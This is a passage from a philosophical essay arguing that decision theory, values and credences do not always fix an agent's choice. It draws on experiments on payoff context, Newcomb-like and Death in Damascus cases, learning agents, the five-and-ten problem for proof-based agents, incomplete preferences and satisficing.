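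In the first experiment, 150 students each made 600 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying a larger amount or nothing. In the narrow condition, the gamble's prize ranged from $16 to $24 and the sure amount from $8 to $12. In the wide condition, the ranges were $8 to $32 and $4 to $16. Every student completed both conditions, one after the other, with 300 choices in each. The same 30 pairs of options appeared in both conditions.

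On the identical pairs, counting only the first condition each student saw, an extra dollar in the sure amount made students 18.6 percentage points more likely to take it in the narrow condition and 13.7 points more likely in the wide one. At those rates, if someone took a sure 10 dollars over a gamble half the time in either condition, raising the sure amount to 12 dollars against the same gamble would raise that share to about 87 per cent after narrow payoffs and 77 per cent after wide ones.

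The published version, *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), adds an experiment in which large payoffs were common in one condition and rare in the other. Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023) reanalysed its data, from 200 people online, in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*. They reproduced the main result, that on identical pairs people took the gamble about 7.5 percentage points more often when large payoffs were common.

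Hertel and colleagues doubt this explanation, however. If people had been learning the range of payoffs in the first experiment, they should have become more sensitive to the common amounts as it went on, but the researchers found no sign of this. The difference between the narrow and wide conditions was also no longer statistically significant once they allowed for how far each pair of payoffs was from the pair just before it. The participants may have been reacting only to the previous pair.

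The second experiment looks weaker still in its first half alone, before anyone changed conditions. People then took the gamble in 76.9 per cent of the identical pairs when large payoffs were common and 75.0 per cent when they were rare, a difference well within chance. When the observations that Frydman and Jin excluded are included, the figures are 64.7 and 69.8 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction. The evidence that recent payoffs affect people's appetite for risk is therefore weaker than the evidence that they affect how sharply people respond to an extra dollar. *Choosers Adapt Value Coding to the Environment, But Do Not Attain Efficiency* reports a separate experiment in which people also adapted to the payoffs around them, though not in the most efficient way.

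For the wide claim, it hardly matters whether people learn a range or react to the previous pair. In both cases, irrelevant earlier offers affect the choice, and a defender of the claim has to explain this effect by the agent's decision theory, values or credences.

### Where preferences and numbers come from

Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed in 2013 that an agent's preferences depend on its *motivating reasons*. In their theory, each option has properties, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. The agent has a fixed *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. Of two options, the agent prefers the one whose combination of motivating properties ranks higher.

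Suppose a person is choosing between job X, which pays over 70 thousand, and job Y, which leaves evenings free and is near their family. Their weighing relation ranks "evenings free and near family" above "pays over 70", and "pays over 70" above "evenings free" alone. If all three properties motivate them, they prefer Y. If being near family has stopped motivating them, or they haven't thought of it, the comparison is between high pay and free evenings, and they prefer X, even though the weighing relation is the same.

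Dietrich and List show that preferences fit this pattern if they meet two conditions, given some assumptions about which sets of reasons can motivate the agent. First, the agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property starts to motivate the agent, the ranking of any two options that both lack it must stay the same. This rules out the job seeker's reversal if the only change is that a feature of the extra job has begun to matter.

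The theory helps to explain how preferences can change while the underlying weighing relation stays the same, but it leaves "values" with two possible meanings. If the word means the weighing relation, values don't fix the choice of job, because that choice also depends on which reasons motivate the agent. If it includes whatever motivates the agent at that moment, then attention or mood can change an agent's values from one minute to the next. The theory also gives only an order of preference, which isn't enough when the agent has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

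Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, asks how an agent could store numbers of the right kind. One suggestion from economics is to store a ranking of all outcomes, including gambles, and work out the utilities from that. Pollock objects that the ranking would be too big. With just 30 features that an outcome may have or lack, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and Pollock thinks a person must care about at least 150 such features.

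Storing a number for each feature and adding them up is far more compact. Exceptions can have their own entries. Suppose ice cream is worth 5, ice cream straight after a pickle is worth 1 and ice cream with a friend is worth 9. For ice cream with a friend after a pickle, the agent adds 1 and 9 and subtracts the 5 it has counted twice, which gives 5. If that is wrong, it can store a separate number for the whole combination. For a feature that varies continuously, such as pay, it can store a formula.

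An agent that works this way would not suffer the job seeker's reversal, since its formulas for pay and free time already share a scale. But it still needs a source for the numbers. Pollock argues that a designer couldn't build them all in, because an agent must know a good deal about the world before it can have a concept like democracy, let alone value it. Pollock also doesn't think the agent could infer them from the facts. Pollock suggests that in people the numbers derive from more basic values, and looks for those first in desires and then in *likings*.

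Pollock's example is a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she goes, she finds the flights tedious and hates the food. She hadn't foreseen the tedious flights, which is an ordinary mistake about consequences, but she had foreseen the food and wrongly expected to like it. We would think her irrational if she still wanted to travel, so evaluation can't start from desires. She can even be wrong about what she likes, since she may tell people for years that she likes foreign travel before noticing that she never enjoys a trip.

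People may estimate their own values, using pleasure and discomfort as evidence. Suppose the traveller is evenly split on whether she values travel, and a miserable trip has a probability of 0.2 if she does and 0.8 if she doesn't. After one such trip, her credence that she values travel falls to 0.2. If she had flu at the time, misery was likely either way, say with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, so her credence falls only to about 0.49. The flu explains the misery away. Paul Schrater and colleagues have built a similar formal model, in which an agent infers how much it prefers an item to different amounts of money.

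On this view, the wide claim could treat uncertainty about one's values as another kind of credence. One difficulty is that there may not always be a fact about what a person values. Two people with identical feelings could disagree about whether a guilty pleasure expresses their values or distorts them, and more feelings might not settle the disagreement. A person who gives up a teenage ideal may have changed their values rather than discovered what they valued all along.

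Second, the problem of scale comes back. Suppose the job seeker thinks it equally likely that a weekly hour of free time is worth 2 thousand to them or only 0.8. Measured in thousands, Y is better than X by 15 × 2 − 20 = 10 on the first hypothesis and worse by 20 − 15 × 0.8 = 8 on the second, so on average Y is ahead by 1. Measured in hours, Y is better by 15 − 20/2 = 5 on the first and worse by 20/0.8 − 15 = 10 on the second, so on average X is ahead by 2.5. The person's credences about their values are the same in both calculations, but which job they take depends on the unit.

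Winsberg's *Managing Values in Science* (2024) avoids this gap by defining values as the utilities of decision theory. On this account, values needn't be mental states. To value A twice as much as B is just to be disposed to choose in certain ways when forced to choose. This is close to the constructivist view of utility, but Winsberg uses it to argue that nobody can write down their values and hand them to someone else.

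His first example is a pedestrian who asks an expert whether there is time to cross before a truck arrives. A plain yes or no combines the expert's estimate of the arrival time with a view about how bad it would be to get hit. In another example, which goes back to Richard Rudner and Richard Jeffrey, someone must decide whether to accept that a belt buckle is sound. If the buckle is faulty, how bad the mistake is depends on whether the owner wears the belt to class or up a mountain. The value of accepting the claim therefore already includes probabilities about how people will use the belt.

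Winsberg grants that values and credences differ, but says they can't be separated in practice. That seems right for a complex scientific model involving thousands of small decisions, but too strong for every case. The job seeker could tell an agent "an hour is worth 2 thousand to me" and let the agent choose. Still, the figure would depend on what the job seeker expected to do with the hour. If it was based on a plan to learn the piano, and the agent knew that the neighbours had banned pianos, the agent would be wrong to use the figure unchanged.

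### Stable values or noisy measurement

A defender of the common picture can accept most of these experimental results and still deny that people build values on the spot. People may have stable utilities that they consult through a noisy process, just as a person can have a stable weight even if a bathroom scale gives slightly different readings. Polanía, Woodford and Ruff (2019), in *Efficient coding of subjective value*, argue that a single process of this kind can explain why people's choices vary, why those choices are biased and how confident people feel about them.

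In Frydman and Jin's model, too, the person's utility for money is linear and never changes. The internal signal of each payoff varies, and the person combines it with expectations from recent experience. If the model is right, earlier payoffs affect choices through beliefs, though it may sound odd that someone could be unsure how much the "20 dollars" on the screen is.

The best evidence for this reading comes from a task in which values play almost no part. The students in Frydman and Jin's first experiment also had to say, as quickly as they could, whether a number was above or below 65. They classified numbers between 56 and 74 correctly 95.0 per cent of the time when all the numbers fell in that range, but only 92.3 per cent of the time when the numbers ranged from 31 to 99. Students with noisier perception of numbers also tended to make noisier choices about gambles, though the correlation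 was only 0.30. At least some of the change in their choices therefore probably came from reading amounts less precisely rather than wanting them less.

The effect of arbitrary starting figures is harder, but not impossible, to explain as random error. Random error alone would scatter people's prices around the same average, whereas the starting figures shifted the average. A defender can say that the figure changed what people expected their price to be before they consulted their feelings. Suppose two people's true price for hearing the sound is 45 cents, but one begins by expecting 30 and the other 60. If each gives equal weight to that expectation and to one accurate impression of the sound, they will ask for 37.5 and 52.5 cents. After nine such impressions, the original expectation makes up only a tenth of the total, so they will ask for 43.5 and 46.5 cents, and the gap between them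 will have shrunk from 15 cents to 3.

If instead the first answer sets a precedent, the gap should persist however often people hear the noise. Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the effect, which favours construction. They also found it when people traded one unpleasant experience for another, so it isn't just that people know how bad the noise is but struggle to put it into cents. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that people who had sampled an experience sometimes had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad. That is hard to reconcile with a stable utility, since even a poor measurement should usually get the sign right.

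Another approach is to let people reconsider. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose among lotteries, and then pointed out any conflicts between the two. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. This suggests that they saw the conflicts as errors. It doesn't show that they were returning to a utility function they already had, since someone can make arbitrary answers consistent by changing whichever one is easiest.

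A better test would combine the two methods. Researchers could give two groups different starting figures, let both hear the noise many times, and then show each person their inconsistent answers and invite them to revise. If both groups ended up near 45 cents, that would be good evidence of an underlying stable value. If each group made its answers consistent around its own starting figure, people would have become consistent without having had a price beforehand.

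## Applying the decision rule when it allows several answers

Suppose an agent has listed its options, formed its credences about the outside world and assigned a utility to every outcome. In the bridge ticket example, it then only has to do the arithmetic. In other problems, it can't do the arithmetic until someone specifies the theory more fully, or it does the arithmetic and finds that the theory permits several options.

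### The parts of a decision theory

Besides a supposition rule and a scoring rule, computing a choice takes a set of available plans, a relation between choices at different times and a learning rule. "Maximise expected utility" names only a scoring rule, which is too little for Newcomb's problem. The states in a decision table should be independent of the agent's acts, but as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, evidential and causal decision theorists require different kinds of independence. Evidential theorists want states whose probability stays the same whichever act the agent performs. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" qualify:

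| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

Causal theorists reject this table, because the prediction is already in place and the agent's act makes it right or wrong. They want states that the act can't influence, such as what is in the opaque box:

| | Box full (c) | Box empty (1 − c) | Expected utility |
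|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000c |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000c + 1,000 |

An agent can maximise expected utility in either table, and the two tables describe the same boxes, predictor and money.

Specifying only the supposition rule can also leave a decision open. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted rule starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the possible gain over it, multiplied by a function of the gain's probability. If the function squares the probability, an agent with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge will be on time values the ticket at −40 + 0.25 × 100 = −15 and refuses it, while an expected utility maximiser values it at 10 and buys it. Squaring the probabilities makes little difference in the first Newcomb table, where one box is now worth 980,100 and both are worth 1,100.

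*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game in which the relation between earlier and later choices matters. Alice draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is in another room but reasons well about Alice.

Alice sees that her card is low. If she chooses the best act given what she now knows, she shows it, because Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing. But a player who shows every low card reveals every high card by not showing it, so her average loss over the two cards is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looked best before it saw anything, so it hides the low card. Both kinds of agent maximise expected utility, and they can have the same values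 and start with the same credences.

Even agents that share all five ingredients can end up choosing differently.

### The nice demon

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a *nice demon* who predicts which of two acts an agent will choose and arranges a reward if the prediction is right. In a simple version, the demon puts 100 in whichever of two boxes, A or B, he predicts the agent will take. The agent is certain that the demon has predicted correctly.

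A causal agent can't affect where the money is, so it values each box by its credence that the money is there. Because the demon is always right, the agent's credence that the money is in A must equal its credence q that it will take A. Box A is therefore worth 100q and B is worth 100(1 − q). An agent that begins 60 per cent confident of taking A values the boxes at 60 and 40, so it takes A, while one that begins 40 per cent confident takes B. Each finds 100 in its box and has no reason to regret its choice.

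The agents have different credences, so strictly speaking the wide claim still holds. But q is the agent's forecast of the choice that the claim is supposed to explain, and the two agents can agree about everything else, including how the demon works and how reliable he is. Insisting that evidence permits only one credence doesn't help much, because if neither agent has any evidence about which box it will take, the natural credence is 0.5. The boxes then tie, and the theory permits either.

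Skyrms calls an act *ratifiable* if it is the best act on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. In symbols, act A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B

where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the credences the agent would have after learning that it will do A. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing passes. An agent that learns it will take one box values that act at 990,000 and taking both at 991,000, while one that learns it will take both values that at 11,000 and taking one at 10,000. With the nice demon, both acts pass, since the chosen box is always worth 100 and the other nothing. Ratifiability therefore can't decide between them.

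In Skyrms's own version, the prizes are unequal. Act 1 pays 1 if the demon predicted it, act 2 pays 2 if he predicted that, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in act 1 and 0.1 in act 2. A causal agent values the acts at 0.9 and 0.2 and takes act 1, the one with the smaller prize. It would prefer act 2 only if its credence in act 1 were below two thirds. An evidential agent values the acts at 1 and 2 and takes act 2, whatever its starting credences, as long as it gives each act some chance. A functional agent also takes act 2, because in its calculation the prediction changes with its output. When the prizes are equal, evidential and functional agents value both acts at 100, and their theories permit either one.

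Skyrms used this case to argue against the hope that evidential and causal decision theory would agree by the moment of action. Once a causal agent has settled on act 1, it values act 1 at 1 and act 2 at 0. The evidential values stay at 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2 throughout deliberation.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the opposite kind of case in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death follows an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions of where the man will be.

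In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the man values his life at 1,000 dollars, fleeing costs 1 dollar, and Death predicts perfectly. If his credence that he will stay is s, staying is worth 1,000(1 − s) and fleeing is worth 1,000s − 1. At s = 0.9, these are 100 and 899, so a causal agent should flee. But once he expects to flee, he also expects Death in Aleppo. At s = 0.1, staying is worth 900 and fleeing 99, so he should now stay, and neither act is ratifiable.

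One proposed fix is to let him keep thinking. He becomes more confident that he will perform whichever act currently looks better, adjusts his credence about where Death will be, and compares the acts again. Under plausible assumptions about the size of these adjustments, he reaches an equilibrium where the acts look equally good. Here that happens when 1,000(1 − s) = 1,000s − 1, which gives s = 0.5005.

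Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, compares two ways of using this equilibrium:

- James Joyce (2012) holds that an agent should use all the free information it can get, including what its own evaluations reveal about what it will do. Only the verdict at equilibrium then counts, and it permits either act.
- Frank Arntzenius (2008) holds that an ideally rational person is at the equilibrium all along. On Armendt's reading, the person should break the tie by randomising, staying with a probability of 0.5005. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead reads Arntzenius as telling people only what to believe and leaving the act open.

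Both repairs restore a single state of belief, but neither determines which act the man chooses. Staying and fleeing are each worth 499.50 dollars at the equilibrium. The cost of the trip can't break this tie, because if fleeing cost 100 dollars, the man would settle on s = 0.55 and still be indifferent.

Randomising gives the man a single recommendation, but the coin then determines where he goes. Randomising must also be one of his options. Paul Weirich imagined a Death who interrupts his schedule to hunt down anyone who randomises. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death can also predict the coin, so the man dies wherever it sends him. Armendt warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

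The same deliberation that removes the effect of the starting credence in the Damascus case magnifies it when agents face the nice demon. If q starts at 0.6, box A looks better, so the agent grows more confident of taking it, which makes A look better still, until q reaches 1. If q starts at 0.4, it falls to 0. There is an equilibrium at 0.5, but any deviation from it grows.

Armendt's own, simpler view is that causal decision theory recommends whichever act is best by the agent's current credences at every moment of deliberation, whether or not the agent ever reaches an equilibrium. A man who has to decide when s is 0.9 should flee, but if he has to decide when s is 0.4, he should stay. The recommended act can therefore depend on when deliberation stops, which may depend on an interruption or on how much the agent would lose by thinking longer.

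Armendt applies this view to a case that Andy Egan designed as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She is a trained shot, but she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Suppose her credence that a shot would hit is 0.9 if she is sure she won't shoot, falling linearly to 0.2 if she is sure she will.

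| Mary's credence that she will shoot | Credence that a shot would hit | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 6.6 |
| 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | −4.6 |

Mary begins by thinking she is unlikely to shoot, so the theory recommends shooting. Egan finds that plainly irrational, because she should confidently expect shooting to turn out worse. Armendt replies that Egan stops following Mary's deliberation after one step. If Mary becomes confident that she will refrain, she should also think she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks good again.

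I think this answers the charge of irrationality, but it concedes that the theory doesn't require every deliberator to act the same way. Two people with Mary's values and starting credences could do different things because one of them stopped thinking earlier. An evidential agent would refrain throughout, since on these figures shooting has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. Evidential and functional agents also have a single answer in Damascus. They expect to meet Death wherever they go, so they stay and save the dollar. If fleeing were free, they would be indifferent too.

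Knowing its own decision theory doesn't always help an agent choose. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows it will end up maximising causal expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, it can be sure of choosing a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain from the start that it will take both boxes. Skyrms's *mean demon* punishes the agent for doing what he predicted. In this case, if the agent can't randomise, no act is ratifiable, so no starting credences are consistent with what the agent supposedly knows about itself.

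### Learners in Newcomb-like settings

An agent may also learn what to do by trial and error, without a theory of suppositions. A *value-based reinforcement learner* keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how these learners behave when their rewards also depend on their *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which they choose each action. In the paper's example of self-driving cars, if other drivers learn that the cars hardly ever take risks, they may cut in front of them more often, so careful driving works less well than it would if the cars did it only occasionally.

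In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p as the learner takes one box. Taking one box pays 10 if it is full and nothing if it is empty. Taking both pays 15 or 5. The average rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5
- the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Under any policy, the learner receives 5 more when it takes both than when it takes one. But the policy as a whole does best when p is 1.

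Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate as it does so, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. This is a version of ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem the learner can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, for an average reward of 5, although always taking one box would earn 10. It behaves like a causal agent without having to be programmed with causal decision theory.

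Other researchers have found that learners that assign values to whole policies end up with the best policy among those they consider. The choice of what a learner estimates therefore affects its decisions much as a supposition rule does.

Sometimes a learner could settle on any of several policies. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a or b. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If the opponent uses the learner's own policy, three policies are ratifiable: always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 and b otherwise. The incentives are the same as in Skyrms's nice demon case with unequal prizes.

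Unlucky early results can keep a learner choosing the action with the smaller prize. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but tries something else a small fraction ε of the time. If it favours b, b earns it 1 − ε on average, while a earns 2ε. As long as ε is below one third, b is the better action given its policy, so the learner has no reason to switch. A second learner with the same program, rewards and ε can stay on a because its first few tries went differently.

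On some other problems, this kind of learner cannot settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner with a small ε strongly favours one city at any moment, so it keeps switching which city it favours. A *softmax* learner, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimates, can settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which the traveller gets 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo, nothing for meeting him in Damascus and 10 for avoiding him. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy when the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough, but often missed it when the randomness decreased too fast.

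Bell and colleagues also tested learners on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the learner's own policy, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept cycling between the actions, and the cycles grew longer. They think no settled pattern exists for these learners, but they have not proved it. If they are right, an observer who knows the program and the rewards must also know how far the run has progressed to predict the next move.

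These are small problems and simple programs, so the results provide little evidence about how people learn. But they show that the rate of exploration, or a schedule for reducing it, can affect the choice even though neither is part of the rewards or the ranking of actions.

### The five-and-ten problem

Some theoretical agents choose by proving theorems about themselves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes one design, *proof-based updateless decision theory*. The agent has a description of the world that includes its own program, and it looks for formal proofs of how much utility results if the program chooses each option. Nobody has to tell the agent where in the world its program is running, because the proofs account for its location.

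This design can fail at a trivial choice. Given a choice between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill, the agent may take the 5-dollar bill even though it cares only about money. This can happen even when it knows its own program and the program of the world, which pays out whichever bill it takes.

The difficulty is that, in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes the five, the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true.

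Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out when this misleads an agent. The agent in the paper has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement is provable, so limited time doesn't affect its choice. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether taking the bill provably yields that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, using a fixed rule to break ties.

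Suppose the agent asks first about a payoff of 5 for the five and a payoff of 0 for the ten.

1. Assume that there is a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten.
2. Then there is also a proof of "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", because the first half of that sentence is provably false.
3. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for the ten. It records 5 for the five.
4. It therefore takes the five and leaves the ten.

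So if there is a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten, then it doesn't take the ten. The formal system can prove this itself. Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that when such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is "the agent doesn't take the ten". The proof assumed in the first step therefore exists, and the agent takes the five without having made a false statement.

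Benson-Tilsen proves that, with a given tie-break rule, the choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff the agent asks about for each action. Applied to the two bills, the theorem gives:

| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | Bill that wins a tie | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | either | five |
| any | 10 | either | ten |
| 0 | 0 | ten | ten |
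| 0 | 0 | five | five |

The last two agents differ only in how they break ties, although the real payoffs don't tie. In all four cases the agent wants only money, knows the full program of the world and picks the bill with the higher recorded payoff.

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called *playing chicken with the universe*. The agent first checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. Taking the action would make the proven statement false, and a sound system can't prove false statements, so no such proof can exist and the misleading sentences never become provable. Benson-Tilsen shows that within this class of agents, only an equivalent strategy guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. The agent must also test the highest possible payoff first for every action. Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfying because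 it works by deliberately limiting the agent's knowledge of itself, and an agent able to edit its own program might delete the rule.

The order of search matters in other designs too. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for the shortest proofs first. It takes the ten in this simple world, where the correct proofs are very short. If someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof can become the shorter one, and the agent then takes the five.

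Giving the agent some uncertainty about itself often fails as well. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It keeps going left because it expects that acting with damaged circuits would be disastrous. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally lets it observe the results, but an action tried unpredictably can have different results from the same action done habitually. For example, a security guard who steals once in a random lapse may get away with it, but an employer who can read character would never hire a guard disposed to steal.

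People have no trouble taking the ten. An agent could also avoid the problem in this simple world by asking how much *any* program that took the ten would receive, rather than what follows if its own program takes it. Benson-Tilsen notes this but wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, which this shortcut would not capture.

It seems fair for a defender of the wide claim to count the order of search as part of the supposition rule, since for these agents the order helps determine what "if I take the ten" implies. But then "proof-based updateless decision theory" names a family of theories, and two agents that both follow it may take different bills.

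### Ties and incomplete preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes decision theory as recommending an option whose utility equals or exceeds that of every other option. Several options can tie. If the bridge ticket costs 50 instead of 40, an agent with a credence of 0.5 values both buying and refusing at zero. One such agent buys out of habit, and another refuses because "no" is the first button on the screen. The two agents have the same decision theory, values and credences but choose differently.

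This is a direct counterexample to the wide claim, but its importance is limited because ordinary ties break easily. If the price drops by a cent, both agents buy. The ties in Death in Damascus are harder to break, because changing the payoffs moves the equilibrium instead of breaking the tie.

Incomplete preferences produce common and robust cases in which the decision rule allows several answers. Completeness was one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but people often can't say how two very different options compare. In the earlier example, job X pays 80 thousand a year and leaves 20 free hours a week, while job Y pays 60 thousand and leaves 35. Suppose the person's values settle only that each weekly free hour is worth between 0.8 and 2 thousand a year. At the lowest rate X is better by 8 thousand, and at the highest Y is better by 10 thousand.

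A natural rule for such a person permits any option that no alternative beats at every rate, so it permits both jobs. It still permits both if X raises its offer to 81 thousand, since X is then ahead by 9 thousand at one end of the range and behind by 9 thousand at the other. The person therefore isn't indifferent between the jobs, because a small raise would have settled the choice if they were. Two people with these same values can take different jobs without either making a mistake.

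Credences can have the same kind of gap. If the evidence about the bridge supports only a range from 0.3 to 0.5, a ticket for 40 has an expected gain of anything from −10 to 10, so the same rule permits both buying and refusing. The theory could include a stricter rule. An agent that ranks options by their lowest expected value in the range refuses the ticket, while for one that uses the middle of the range, 0.4, buying and refusing tie again. The instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't determine which of these rules to use, because the agent has no single expected utility to maximise.

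Allowing several answers may not be a defect if the model is meant as an ideal, since an ideal can permit several choices, just as the rules of chess permit several moves. But it is a defect in a description of a mechanism, because an agent that acts must have some way of picking one.

The way the agent picks can also affect its later outcomes. Suppose a person has accepted X at 81 thousand and gets the chance to swap it for Y. The rule permits the swap. The next day the person can swap Y for X at 80 thousand, and the rule permits that too. Someone who makes both swaps ends up in the original job with a thousand a year less. An agent that applies the rule to whole plans would exclude this sequence, because keeping the first offer is better by a thousand at every rate. The rule would still permit it either to keep X at 81 thousand or to swap once and stay with Y.

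## Deciding with limited time and computation

The agents in the earlier examples did their arithmetic instantly and without effort, which real agents can't do. Schwarz gives an example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Someone offers a person £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The person only has to say "181 and 457". This answer follows from facts about multiplication that the person already knows, and by the laws of probability, whatever follows from certainties is also certain. An agent that maximised expected utility exactly would therefore answer at once, but hardly any human could.

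Suppose two people each have a minute to factor 82,717 and can test one divisor every two seconds. Both know the list of primes, and both know that one factor must be below 288, because the square root of 82,717 is about 287.6. The first works up from 2 and would need 84 seconds to reach the factor 181, on the 42nd try. The second works down from 283 and reaches it on the 20th try, after 40 seconds. They want the same money and know the same arithmetic, but only the second gets paid, because they test the divisors in a different order. The order of proof search likewise determined which bill the proof-based agents took.

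If credences must obey the laws of probability, both people are already certain of the answer, and the wide claim wrongly predicts that both will give it. If credences are whatever people have worked out so far, the two people's credences differ by the end of the minute, but only because they searched in different orders. The order of search is not part of their decision theory, their values or the credences they started with.

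A full list of credences is also hard to store, because it grows as fast as the list of utilities that Pollock thought too big to store. Designers of artificial agents shorten both lists with simplifying assumptions, for example that the next state of the world depends only on the present one. Even then, according to Schwarz, exact calculation is usually infeasible.

Expected utility theory doesn't require an agent to calculate. Suppose turning left is worth 10 to a driver, turning right is worth 4, and working out which is better reduces the payoff by 1. Calculating first yields 9, so it is best to turn left without calculating. In terms of Thoma's distinction between judging and guiding, this can be used to judge the driver's choice, but it can't guide a driver who doesn't yet know which way is better. Schwarz suggests that habits, plans and rules of thumb often lead people to the best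 act with little computation. However, two drivers with the same values and beliefs can have different habits.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a way of choosing that people could carry out. The agent sets an *aspiration level*, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. Economists and psychologists call this *satisficing*.

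Suppose options A, B and C are worth 6, 9 and 7 to an agent that will accept anything worth at least 6.5. If it searches in the order A, B, C, it rejects A and takes B. If it starts with C, it takes C and never looks at B. Other aspiration levels give different results:

| Order of search | Level 5 | Level 6.5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | B |
| A, C, B | A | C | B |
| B first | B | B | B |
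| C first | C | C | B |

The agent's values are the same throughout the table. Only a level above 7 makes the order irrelevant, and an agent that hasn't seen the options can't know that the level must be above 7. Simon acknowledged this gap. A chess player who finds a forced win usually plays it without looking for another, and he wrote that we have no theory to predict which win the player will find first. Someone selling a house is easier to predict, because the offers arrive in a definite order.

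Simon also showed how a well-informed seller could calculate the right level. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be 12, 15 or 18 thousand dollars, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The last offer is worth 15 thousand on average, so with two days left the seller should refuse 12, accept 18, and be indifferent about 15. Having two days left is therefore worth (18 + 15 + 15)/3 = 16 thousand on average, so with three days left the seller should accept only 18.

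But this seller has to know the chances of every future offer. Simon suggested that a seller who doesn't know these chances would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in. Two such sellers could begin at the same price and adjust at different speeds, so that one accepts an offer of 15 that the other turns down.

### Searching a screen for money

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people choose like this. They showed New York University students lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words, each worth its answer in dollars. Simpler sums had three additions and subtractions, and harder ones had seven. The students could take as long as they liked, and they received the value of their choices in two randomly drawn rounds.

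In this first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time and gave up $3.12 per round on average, or 17 per cent of the most they could have earned. Longer lists and harder sums made matters worse:

| Options on the list | Simpler sums: best option missed | Average loss | Harder sums: best option missed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
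| 10 | 7% | $0.41 | 24% | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | $1.10 | 56% | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | $2.30 | 65% | $7.12 |

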